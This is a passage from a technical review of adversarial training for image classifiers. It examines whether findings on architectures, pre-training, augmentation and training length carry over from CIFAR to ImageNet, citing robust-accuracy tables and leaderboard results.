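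The other changes were a new input stage, squeeze-and-excitation blocks (which rescale each channel according to its average over the image), and the SiLU activation function. The table shows the results of adding them one after another on ImageNet, under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 30.59% | |
| Deeper and narrower stages | 33.87% | +3.28 |
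| New input stage | 34.90% | +1.03 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 36.43% | +1.53 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 39.65% | +3.22 |

These gains are well established, since each row averages three training runs and the standard deviations are at most 0.31 points. Peng and colleagues then applied all the rules together with multi-step training and tested the networks with AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Standard | Redesigned | Gain | Share of error removed |
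|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | none | 49.97% | 50.94% | +0.97 | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | none | 23.78% | 24.99% | +1.21 | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | none | 34.96% | 44.14% | +9.18 | 14.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | none | 39.78% | 46.26% | +6.48 | 10.8% |
| ImageNet | WRN-101-2 | none | 42.00% | 48.94% | +6.94 | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | none | 50.19% | 52.13% | +1.94 | 3.9% |
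| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 65.02% | 66.33% | +1.31 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 71.07% | +0.38 | 1.3% |

With ResNet-50, the only network tested on all three datasets, the ImageNet gain of 9.18 points is more than seven times as large as the gain on either CIFAR dataset. Part of the ImageNet gain may come from a different training recipe, because the baseline of 34.96% equals the score of a ResNet-50 that another team released. The one-step comparison doesn't have this problem, and the gain there is also nine points.

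The redesign may also require more computation, because Peng and colleagues matched the number of parameters but not the number of operations. Their earlier network, RobArch-S, has about as many parameters as the redesigned ResNet-50 and almost the same robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues list RobArch-S at 6.3 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for a standard ResNet-50.

About two thirds of the ImageNet gain comes from classifying clean images better. Clean accuracy rose by 6.3 points, and boundary error fell by 2.9 points. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. This fits the idea that a standard ResNet-50 is too weak for adversarial training on ImageNet, so a better design helps more there than on CIFAR-10.

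On CIFAR-10, the redesign helps least with the strongest training recipe. With 50 million generated images, its lead is 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. The network topped RobustBench for a time, but that ranking is little evidence of the design rules' value. The gains with one million images are larger, up to 3.45 points for WRN-28-10, but that network's baseline of 61.66% looks low. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports 63.35% for the same network, also trained for 400 epochs with one million images. Against that baseline, the gain would be about half as large.

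Independent evidence from CIFAR-10 also favors deeper networks. Gowal and colleagues compared a WRN-46-15 with a wider but shallower WRN-28-20 that took about the same time to train. The deeper network was more robust by 0.96 points without extra images and by 0.66 points with them.

### Findings that seemed to reverse on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues also describe two CIFAR findings that they believe reverse on ImageNet. One is Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that squeeze-and-excitation blocks reduce robustness on CIFAR-10. In Peng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the blocks added two points to a standard ResNet-50.

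Peng and colleagues suspected that the reduction ratio, a setting of the block, caused the disagreement. The block feeds the channel averages through a small two-layer network to compute the scaling factors. With 256 channels and a ratio of 4, that network has 64 hidden values, and with a ratio of 64 it has only four. Huang and colleagues had tried only a ratio of 16, so Peng and colleagues trained a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with six different ratios:

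| Reduction ratio | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in robust accuracy | +0.76 | +0.75 | +0.73 | +0.51 | −0.18 | −0.94 |

The blocks help on CIFAR-10 at low ratios, so the results on the datasets may not conflict. But the ratio can't be the full explanation, because a ratio of 16 also helped in this experiment. Either something else differed in the earlier study, or the effect is so small that its sign was due to chance.

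The second supposed reversal concerns activation functions with learnable parameters. In earlier work on CIFAR-10, two learnable versions of SiLU beat plain SiLU with WRN-28-10 but not with ResNet-18. On ImageNet, plain SiLU reached 34.1% and the better of the two learnable versions 33.8%. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and the learnable version was 0.7 points ahead at a radius of 8/255, so the evidence is too weak to establish a reversal.

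### The convolutional stem

The first layers of a network, called its stem, reduce the image to a smaller grid. In a ViT or ConvNeXt, a patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and converts each one in a single step. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional stem, which reduces the image gradually through overlapping filters and barely changes the number of parameters. Their stem for the small ConvNeXt has two 3×3 convolutions that each halve the grid's width and height, and their stem for ViT has four convolutions.

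To isolate the effect, they trained each network from random initialization for 50 epochs with two attack steps, using only ℓ∞ perturbations. They then tested the networks against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks as well. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values, so an ℓ1 attack can change a few values a lot. The radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. Each table cell gives the robust accuracy with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem.

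| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 40.0% | 4.0% → 23.8% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% → 34.4% | 35.5% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 20.4% |

Isotropic ConvNeXt uses convolutions but, like a ViT, keeps the same spatial resolution throughout. For ConvNeXt-T, the main benefit is against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, where the gains are around ten points. The ℓ∞ gain is only 0.5 points and could be chance, so testing against ℓ∞ attacks alone would miss this benefit.

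The pattern remained when Singh and colleagues improved initialization and augmentation and trained for 300 epochs. The stem then added 0.9 points of ℓ∞ robustness for ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 for ViT-S, and about ten points or more of ℓ2 robustness for both. For the larger ConvNeXt-B, trained for 50 epochs, the ℓ∞ gain was only 0.04 points. They could not explain why the stem helps so much against unseen attacks.

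Peng and colleagues found further support in ResNet-50 experiments, where a stem with non-overlapping 4×4 patches gave 31.7% robust accuracy. Moving the patches closer together to increase their overlap raised this to 32.4%, 32.8% and finally 33.2%. Their convolutional stem reached 33.1%, so the overlap seems to account for most of its advantage.

This change has no direct counterpart in the usual CIFAR networks. A WideResNet for CIFAR has no patch stem to replace, because it already begins with an overlapping 3×3 convolution that keeps the full 32×32 grid. Experiments with WideResNets on CIFAR therefore could not have revealed the benefit.

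### Transformers against convolutional networks on ImageNet

Early comparisons suggesting that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks often used a large transformer and a small ResNet. Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have similar numbers of parameters and similar clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, DeiT-S reached 35.50% robust accuracy, compared with 26.41% for the standard ResNet-50. With GELU, which DeiT-S already used, ResNet-50 reached 35.51%, so the transformer's apparent advantage came from its activation function.

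The two networks still used different training recipes because neither worked well with the other's. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of accuracy under PGD when trained with the ResNet recipe, and ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimizer. Even with its own recipe, DeiT-S reached only 4% accuracy against a five-step attack until Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs.

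Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) argued for transformers in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. With the usual transformer recipe, their small XCiT reached only 28.7%, well below the ResNet-50 with GELU. A recipe with lighter augmentation, higher weight decay and a gradually increasing radius raised it to 41.8%, and their largest XCiT reached 47.6%. They concluded that earlier transformers had done poorly because of their training, not their architecture.

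But ConvNeXt also gained from better training recipes. The next table therefore compares networks of similar size that the same team trained with the same recipe. Singh and colleagues' networks have the convolutional stem. Liu and colleagues' networks belong to the ARES collection, for which the team benchmarked 55 ImageNet models.

| Recipe | Parameters | ViT | XCiT or Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
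| Debenedetti and colleagues | 22–29 million | 37.9% | 41.8% (XCiT) | 44.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | 23–29 million | 48.1% | – | 49.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | 87–89 million | 54.7% | – | 56.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 88–89 million | – | 56.2% (Swin) | 55.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 197–198 million | – | 59.6% (Swin) | 58.5% |

ConvNeXt beats the plain ViT in all three comparisons and beats XCiT under the recipe designed for XCiT. Swin leads ConvNeXt by 0.3 and 1.1 points, or 17 and 54 of the 5,000 test images, so the two are nearly level. Reznik and colleagues describe the same optimizer, schedule and three-step attack for both of the larger ARES networks, so that comparison is fair.

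Whether a network uses attention or convolution therefore seems to matter less than whether its grid shrinks in stages, as it does in both Swin and ConvNeXt. Results for isotropic ConvNeXt, which has convolutions but no stages, support this. With Singh and colleagues' full recipe and the convolutional stem, it reached 45.9%, below both ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T. However, ConvNeXt-T has about a quarter more parameters than the other two, so the test isn't perfectly controlled.

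The ranking of architectures can also depend on the threat model. Singh and colleagues' larger ViT trails ConvNeXt-B by 1.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks but leads it by 7 points under ℓ2 attacks and by 9 under ℓ1 attacks.

A fixed training recipe can also make an architecture look less robust than it can be. Peng and colleagues trained many networks with the one-step recipe designed for ResNets. Under ten-step PGD, ResNet-50 reached 30.4% accuracy, Swin-T 18.5% and ConvNeXt-T 10.5%. With the recipe from Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T reaches about 50% under AutoAttack, a harder attack, when it has the convolutional stem, and nearly as much without it. A researcher who used only the ResNet recipe would have rejected ConvNeXt-T, which became one of the best architectures on ImageNet.

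### What remains of ConvNeXt's lead on CIFAR

Singh and colleagues also took their ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet for a radius of 8/255, fine-tuned them on smaller datasets, and compared them with XCiT networks from Debenedetti and colleagues. All scores are for the same radius.

| Dataset | Small XCiT | ConvNeXt-T | Large XCiT | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 25.0% | 29.6% | 28.7% | 33.2% |
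| Flowers-102 | 47.9% | 50.9% | – | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.2% | 32.3% | 35.1% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 58.2% |

ConvNeXt leads by about 4.5 points on ImageNet, but the two families are level on CIFAR. ConvNeXt kept most of its lead on Flowers-102, a small set of flower photographs given to the networks at 224×224 pixels. This suggests that image size matters more here than the number of training images, although one such dataset is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues expect that better fine-tuning settings would improve their CIFAR scores. Their networks were already two to five points more accurate on clean CIFAR images.

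### Robust transformers on CIFAR

Singh and colleagues write that transformers and related architectures "hardly work" on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues used a WRN-28-10 as their CIFAR baseline because it does better at low resolution. The fine-tuned XCiTs show that transformers trained first on ImageNet can be robust on CIFAR, but the largest still scores lower than the 59.53% that Carmon and colleagues got from a WRN-28-10 trained with outside photographs.

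In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained plain ViTs for CIFAR without using ImageNet. They cut each image into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels and used ten-step TRADES with the 50 million generated images used for the 2023 WideResNet record. An epoch in that recipe is 50,000 images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Epochs | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
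|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million | 10,000 | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

At 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 matches WRN-70-16 with a third of the parameters and 56% of the operations per image. Its lead of 0.6 points is too small to matter much, especially since Wu and colleagues chose the TRADES weight by comparing test scores. With the weight that works best for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 scores 70.98%. A WideResNet can also score well at a small size, as Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8 reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters.

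The longest run is more convincing, because ViT-L/2 beat Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 by 1.3 points with fewer parameters and a sixth as many generated images, which were of slightly lower quality. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for WRN-70-16, but it trained for three times as many epochs.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether their optimizer, Lion, explained the difference. Lion raised a WRN-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The ViT depended on Lion, however, and reached only 75% clean accuracy with the optimizer WideResNets normally use.

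The generated images contributed much more. In 1,000-epoch runs, ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% under 40-step PGD with CIFAR-10's own images alone and 73.8% when nine tenths of its training images were generated. The lower score is close to the 58.2% that Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached under a 40-step PGD attack without extra images, though the WideResNet's clean accuracy was eight points higher. Transformers can therefore learn robustness from 50,000 small images, but they need far more to beat WideResNets.

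They also need a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a group of 128 of Google's AI chips, at 10.3 updates per second for ViT-B/2 and 3.2 for ViT-L/2. With 1,024 images per update, the 2,000-epoch run of ViT-B/2 would take about 2.6 hours and the 10,000-epoch run of ViT-L/2 about 43 hours, or roughly 5,500 chip hours. In arithmetic operations, the short ViT-B/2 run comes to

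$$27 \times 2 \times 21.85\times10^9 \times 10^8 \approx 1.2\times10^{20},$$

where 27 is the number of forward passes that a ten-step TRADES update is worth. That is about one and a half times the estimate for 300 epochs of ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet. The long ViT-L/2 run would take about 16 times as much again.

The old ranking of architectures on CIFAR therefore reflected limited data and compute more than small image size. WideResNets perform better under those limits, but transformers catch up or lead when trained on tens of millions of images for thousands of epochs. A low-compute CIFAR experiment comparing a ViT with a WideResNet is a poor guide to which one to train on ImageNet.

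## Pre-training, augmentation and length of training

Most advice on starting weights, augmentation (random changes to the training images), number of epochs and settings such as weight decay comes from small datasets, and Singh and colleagues tested much of it on ImageNet. Starting from an ordinarily trained network helps on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Longer training helps on ImageNet but can do harm on CIFAR-10. The best augmentation for an ImageNet network depends on its architecture and its starting weights.

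### Advice from small datasets

- Stop early. Rice and colleagues recommend keeping the network from the point where robust accuracy peaks. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 held-out training images were enough to find a network within 0.2 points of the best one.
- Average the weights and use CutMix. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) give this advice in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion.
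- Tune weight decay, which Pang and colleagues found could change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points.
- Start transformers from a clean network, and don't train them for longer. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, drew these conclusions from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They also recommend CutMix and MixUp, which blends two whole images and their labels, but not RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions.

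### Robust overfitting on CIFAR and ImageNet

An ordinary network can classify every training image correctly without losing test accuracy, so people usually train for as long as their compute allows. In adversarial training, long runs can cause robust overfitting, where robust test accuracy declines as the network fits details of the attacked training images that don't generalize to new ones. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the decline to memorization of one-hot labels, which give a single class all the probability.

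Rice and colleagues measured this decline with PGD attacks on four datasets. In the table, "final" is an average over the last five epochs, and the last column gives the change in clean accuracy between the best and final networks.

| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | +0.5 |
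| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | +1.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | −13.5 |

The decline is largest on ImageNet, but the evidence there is the weakest. Rice and colleagues continued training a released ResNet-50 instead of training from scratch, and they had no record of how long it had originally been trained. Its robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3% and then fell. The standard deviation over the last five epochs was 8.9 points, compared with 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

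On the small datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, but on ImageNet both fell sharply. Unstable training could also cause both to drop, so this run doesn't show that robust overfitting occurs in ordinary ImageNet training.

ImageNet's smaller radius is a reason to expect less robust overfitting there. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports none when the training radius is small. The ℓ2 results from Rice and colleagues fit this. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 permits much smaller perturbations than an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined by 2.7 points with the ℓ2 radius, compared with 8.2 with the ℓ∞ radius. The declines on SVHN were 1.2 and 6.6 points, but on CIFAR-100 they were closer, at 5.7 and 6.7.

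### Longer training

Mo and colleagues doubled training from 40 to 80 epochs and found that neither ViT-B nor Swin-B became more robust. Rice and colleagues found something similar with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, where extending one learning-rate schedule from 200 to 300 epochs lowered both the model's best and final robust accuracy.

On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues found the opposite. They started with random weights, random crops and 50 epochs of two-step training, then added one change at a time. The table shows how many points of robust accuracy each change gained.

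| Network | Starting score | Clean pre-training | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | +4.5 | +4.9 | +2.1 | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | +4.6 | +5.3 | +2.0 | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | +7.2 | −0.4 | +5.7 | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | +8.3 | +0.3 | +3.8 | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | +7.3 | +0.1 | +4.8 | 44.0% |
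| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | +9.9 | −0.3 | +4.1 | 48.1% |

Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 helped all six networks. ConvNeXt-T rose from 46.5% to 48.6% and ViT-S from 39.2% to 44.0%. Two larger networks with convolutional stems also improved when trained for 250 epochs instead of 50, ConvNeXt-B by 1.8 points and ViT-B by 2.1. Each score comes from a single run, but gains in all eight cases are unlikely to be chance.

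The CIFAR-10 measurements may still be correct, because the two teams tested very different amounts of training. Eighty epochs on CIFAR-10 amount to 4 million attacked images, while 50 epochs on ImageNet amount to 64 million and 300 to 384 million. Mo and colleagues trained for only ten epochs in their ImageNet check to save time, and their ViT-B reached at most 34.6%. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B reached 50.0% after 50 epochs with a different recipe.

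These gains also don't rule out robust overfitting on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues followed the advice on early stopping and used 4,000 held-out images to choose the most robust network from each run, so their scores would not show a decline after the peak. In their results, a longer run reaches a higher peak but uses about six times the compute.

### Starting from a clean network

Clean pre-training means training a network on unperturbed images before training it adversarially. Mo and colleagues found it necessary for transformers even on CIFAR-10. Their ViT-B correctly classified only about 30% of the attacked training images when adversarial training started from random weights. Starting from weights pre-trained on clean ImageNet images raised robust test accuracy by about 16 points on average.

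The advice carries over to ImageNet, where pre-training added between 4.5 and 9.9 points. Singh and colleagues used networks pre-trained on the same ImageNet images, so the gains probably come from an easier start to training rather than from new data. A CIFAR-10 network that starts from ImageNet weights, by contrast, benefits indirectly from 1.28 million additional photographs.

A larger pre-training set didn't help on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Mo and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images, was no better for CIFAR-10 than pre-training on ImageNet, and may have been slightly worse. In three comparisons on ImageNet, Singh and colleagues found that a larger pre-training set changed robust accuracy by +0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 points.

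Pre-training saves compute only if someone else has already done it. For their small networks with convolutional stems, Singh and colleagues copied most of the weights from public networks, then ran 100 epochs of ordinary training themselves. Those 100 epochs took about as much compute as 43 epochs of two-step adversarial training. A fair test would give the randomly initialized network 43 more epochs of adversarial training. This might close part of the gap, since the other long runs also gained from extra training.

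### Light or heavy augmentation

Researchers disagree about augmentation even on ImageNet. The usual recipe for modern networks combines MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing, which blanks out part of the image. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a small XCiT without these four, and its robust accuracy rose from 29.4% to 38.8%. But when Singh and colleagues added them to ConvNeXt-T's training, robust accuracy rose by 4.9 points.

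The starting weights probably explain much of the conflict. Both teams found that training a ConvNeXt-T from random weights failed completely with heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch once they started from a network pre-trained without adversarial examples. Debenedetti and colleagues always started from random weights, so their network had to learn to recognize objects, cope with distorted images and resist attacks all at once.

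Heavy augmentation may also weaken the training attack. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss $L_k$ that a $k$-step attack reaches with the loss $L_{200}$ from a 200-step attack:

$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}}.$$

If one step raises the loss to 1.6 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, then $d_1 = -0.2$, meaning one step falls 20% short. One-step attacks came much closer to the 200-step loss on the lightly augmented XCiT than on the heavily augmented one. A network trained on weak attacks learns less about strong ones. But this effect can't be decisive for every network, because Singh and colleagues reached 46.4% with heavy augmentation and a one-step attack.

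Part of the gain Singh and colleagues measured comes from their simple baseline, which used only random crops. They also tried the light recipe from Debenedetti and colleagues, which adds horizontal flips and small colour changes. The networks in this table have convolutional stems and trained for 50 epochs from clean weights.

| Augmentation | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 44.3% | 42.2% |
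| Light | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| Heavy | 44.0% | 47.5% |

For ConvNeXt-T, flips and colour changes account for 3.1 of the 5.3 points. The heavy augmentation step also added weight averaging and label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, but neither seems to have mattered much. Heavy augmentation made no difference to ViT-S over 50 epochs. It might help over 300, but Singh and colleagues didn't train for 300 epochs without it.

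On CIFAR-10, these augmentations have less effect when early stopping is already in use. In tests by Rice and colleagues, MixUp raised the peak robust accuracy of a small ResNet by 0.4 points, and cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, didn't raise it. Mo and colleagues reported 48.3% for ViT-B before they adopted CutMix and MixUp, and 49.1% after. RandAugment made their ViT-B worse. A researcher who dismissed strong augmentation because of these results would have missed a gain of a few points for a ConvNeXt on ImageNet.

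### Weight averaging and weight decay

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, $\bar\theta$, and moves it slightly towards the current weights $\theta$ after each update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

With $\tau = 0.999$, the averaged copy of the weights mostly reflects the last 1,000 or so updates, which is about one epoch in the small ImageNet runs. Singh and colleagues observed little or no effect on robustness but gave no figures. A plausible explanation is that their learning rate falls smoothly to nearly zero, so the weights hardly move at the end of training and averaging them would change little. Checking this would require a run with a different learning rate schedule.

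The advice to tune weight decay carries over, but the best value doesn't. Singh and colleagues found no value better than their default of 0.05, and raising it to 0.5 lowered ConvNeXt-T's score by 20 points and ViT-S's from 44.0% to 37.2%. Debenedetti and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for XCiT, adding 3.0 points.

High weight decay doesn't always harm ConvNeXt-T either. The model reached 44.4% in the light recipe with a weight decay of 0.5. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay helps because it replaces some of the regularization that heavy augmentation provided. If so, the two settings need to be tuned together, and a weight decay value from a CIFAR recipe with different augmentation is of little use.

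Advice about which optimizer to use for transformers also doesn't hold in general. Mo and colleagues say that adversarial training of ViTs requires SGD, the simplest standard optimizer. On CIFAR-10, their ViT-B reached 49.1% with SGD and 46.8% with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. But Singh and colleagues used AdamW for all their ImageNet networks, including ViTs that scored above 50%, so SGD isn't necessary, though it might have done even better.

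### Making the attack easier at first

Another way to ease the start of training is to weaken the attack for the first few epochs. Debenedetti and colleagues did this by gradually increasing the attack radius from zero. They developed their recipe on ImageNet-100 with a very small XCiT, because repeating all the tests on full ImageNet with a larger one would have taken over 2,600 hours on Google's TPU chips. They then applied the recipe to full ImageNet, which provides rare evidence of how individual settings carry over from a subset. The ImageNet-100 scores use only the first attack in AutoAttack.

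| Change | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual radius, 10 epochs | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| Light augmentation instead of heavy | +3.8 | +9.4 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | about +3 | +3.0 |

All three changes helped on both datasets, but their ranking by size of gain differed. The gradual radius gave one of the larger gains for the very small network but the smallest for the bigger one. Random erasing made no difference to robust accuracy on ImageNet-100 but lowered it by 1.2 points on ImageNet. Since the network changed along with the dataset, we can't tell which caused the differences.

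Mo and colleagues developed two warm-up methods for transformers. One randomly blocks the attack's gradient from passing through attention layers, and the other removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. Both fade out over the first 5 to 20 epochs on the small datasets. The next table gives robust accuracy with neither method and with both.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | ImageNet |
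|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.1% → 50.0% | 67.0% → 69.6% | 28.8% → 34.6% |
| Swin-B | 46.9% → 47.5% | 74.6% → 76.2% | 37.9% → 38.6% |

Warm-ups help both networks on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR-10. Swin-B gains about the same amount on each. ViT-B gains much more on ImageNet, 5.8 points, but its baseline was trained for only ten epochs and was far from the best it could reach. Warm-ups seem most useful when ordinary training is going badly. On CIFAR-10, they raised a small ConViT, a transformer with some features of convolutional networks, from 30.6% to 48.9%. They would probably help less in a longer ImageNet run.

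The same experiments show that choosing an architecture on CIFAR-10 is risky. A small Swin scored 5 points below a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but 11 points above it on Imagenette. Both networks had clean pre-training on ImageNet, whose images are the same size as Imagenette's. The Imagenette scores are rough because they appear to come from only 500 test images.

### Does CIFAR training overfit while ImageNet training underfits?

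Xie and Yuille suggest that ImageNet networks underfit, which would explain why longer training helps on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The most direct way to test this is to look at training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' wide ResNet clearly overfitted, with accuracy about 50 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images.

Comparable figures for ImageNet are hard to find, but training loss gives some indication. In the smooth-activation experiments by Xie and colleagues, the better ResNet-50 had a training loss of 2.59. If that is ordinary cross-entropy, the network gave the correct class of an attacked training image a typical probability of only $e^{-2.59} \approx 7.5\%$, so it was far from memorizing its training set.

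Experiments with generated images on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the number of different images matters more than their size. Longer training lowered a WRN-28-10's best robust accuracy when it had only the original images, but raised it when there were millions of generated ones.

But several results don't fit a simple division between the two datasets. The ViT-B that Mo and colleagues trained from random weights underfitted CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T, although it makes the training images harder to fit and should hurt a network that already underfits. Stronger weight decay helped XCiT on ImageNet, which is just as hard to reconcile with underfitting. So a network's architecture and starting weights matter as well as the dataset.

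"Underfitting" also covers two problems: a network may be too small to fit the attacked images, or it may be large enough but training may fail to find good weights. Clean pre-training doesn't change what a network can represent, yet it added as much as 9.9 points on ImageNet. So poor optimization accounts for a good part of the shortfall, at least in 50-epoch runs. The gains from deeper ResNets on ImageNet suggest that size matters too.

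If memorization of one-hot labels were a serious problem on ImageNet, label smoothing should help. Singh and colleagues tried smoothing values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and found differences of at most 0.2 points. This is only weak evidence that memorization isn't a serious problem, because MixUp and CutMix had already softened the labels in those runs.

ImageNet's smaller perturbation radius could also explain the difference between the datasets. An experiment could separate the effect of the radius from that of the images by training the same kind of network on both datasets at both radii and measuring robust accuracy on training and test images.

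### From ImageNet back to CIFAR

Robustness learned on ImageNet can also improve CIFAR networks. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on downsampled ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR. Debenedetti and colleagues compared it with their own fine-tuned networks at a radius of 8/255:

| Network | Starting point | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
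|---|---|---|---|
| Small XCiT | Random weights | 39.5% | – |
| Small XCiT | Random weights, with generated images | 47.9% | – |
| Small XCiT | Robust on ImageNet, heavy recipe | 54.4% | 31.0% |
| Small XCiT | Robust on ImageNet, light recipe | 56.1% | 32.2% |
| WRN-28-10 | Robust on downsampled ImageNet | 54.9% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Robust on ImageNet | 41.6% | 22.0% |

Pre-training on ImageNet raised the XCiT's score on CIFAR-10 by 16.7 points, even though the pre-trained model was fine-tuned for only 20 epochs and the one starting from random weights was trained for 300. The WideResNet seems to have gained only about four points, judging by the 50.96% that *Robust Alignment* reports for a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Transformers apparently depend more on good initial weights than WideResNets do.

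A robust ImageNet network doesn't always make a good CIFAR network. The ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet scored about eight points lower than the one Peng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without ImageNet. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the change in image size is the cause, since the network was pre-trained on 224×224 images and then used on 32×32 ones.

Improvements to the ImageNet recipe also produce smaller gains on CIFAR. The light recipe added 13.1 points for the small XCiT on ImageNet at 4/255. After pre-training at 8/255 and fine-tuning, its advantage was 5.5 points on Flowers-102 and 2.9 on Caltech-101, which both have larger images than CIFAR, but only 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. The difference in radius may explain part of the drop from 13.1, but it can't explain the differences among the four fine-tuning results, which all use the same radius.

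Fine-tuning needs its own recipes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) notes that findings from training with random initial weights don't necessarily apply to fine-tuning. It also criticizes earlier benchmarks for using the same hyper-parameters for every configuration, and tunes them separately for each. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) starts from clean weights, as Mo and colleagues did. To address poor transfer, it changes the radius on a schedule during fine-tuning instead of using the full radius from the first epoch.

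## The same methods on the CIFAR and ImageNet leaderboards

Controlled comparisons cover only a few of the methods tried on CIFAR. The public leaderboards list many more, and some methods appear on several of them, so we can check whether their ranking holds across datasets. The ranking mostly holds between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also seems to hold between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only seven works appear on both leaderboards, and much of the agreement comes from differences in networks and training data.

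### The leaders in May 2026

The table shows the top entries on the three ℓ∞ leaderboards kept by Croce and colleagues, as of 22 May 2026. It gives the best known robust accuracy, which takes into account adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack.

| Place | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16, 73.71% | WRN-70-16, 42.66% | MIMIR Swin-L, 59.68% |
| 2 | MeanSparse WRN-94-16, 73.10% | MeanSparse WRN-70-16, 42.25% | ARES Swin-L, 59.56% |
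| 3 | WRN-82-8, 71.59% | MixedNUTS, 41.80% | MeanSparse Swin-L, 58.92% |
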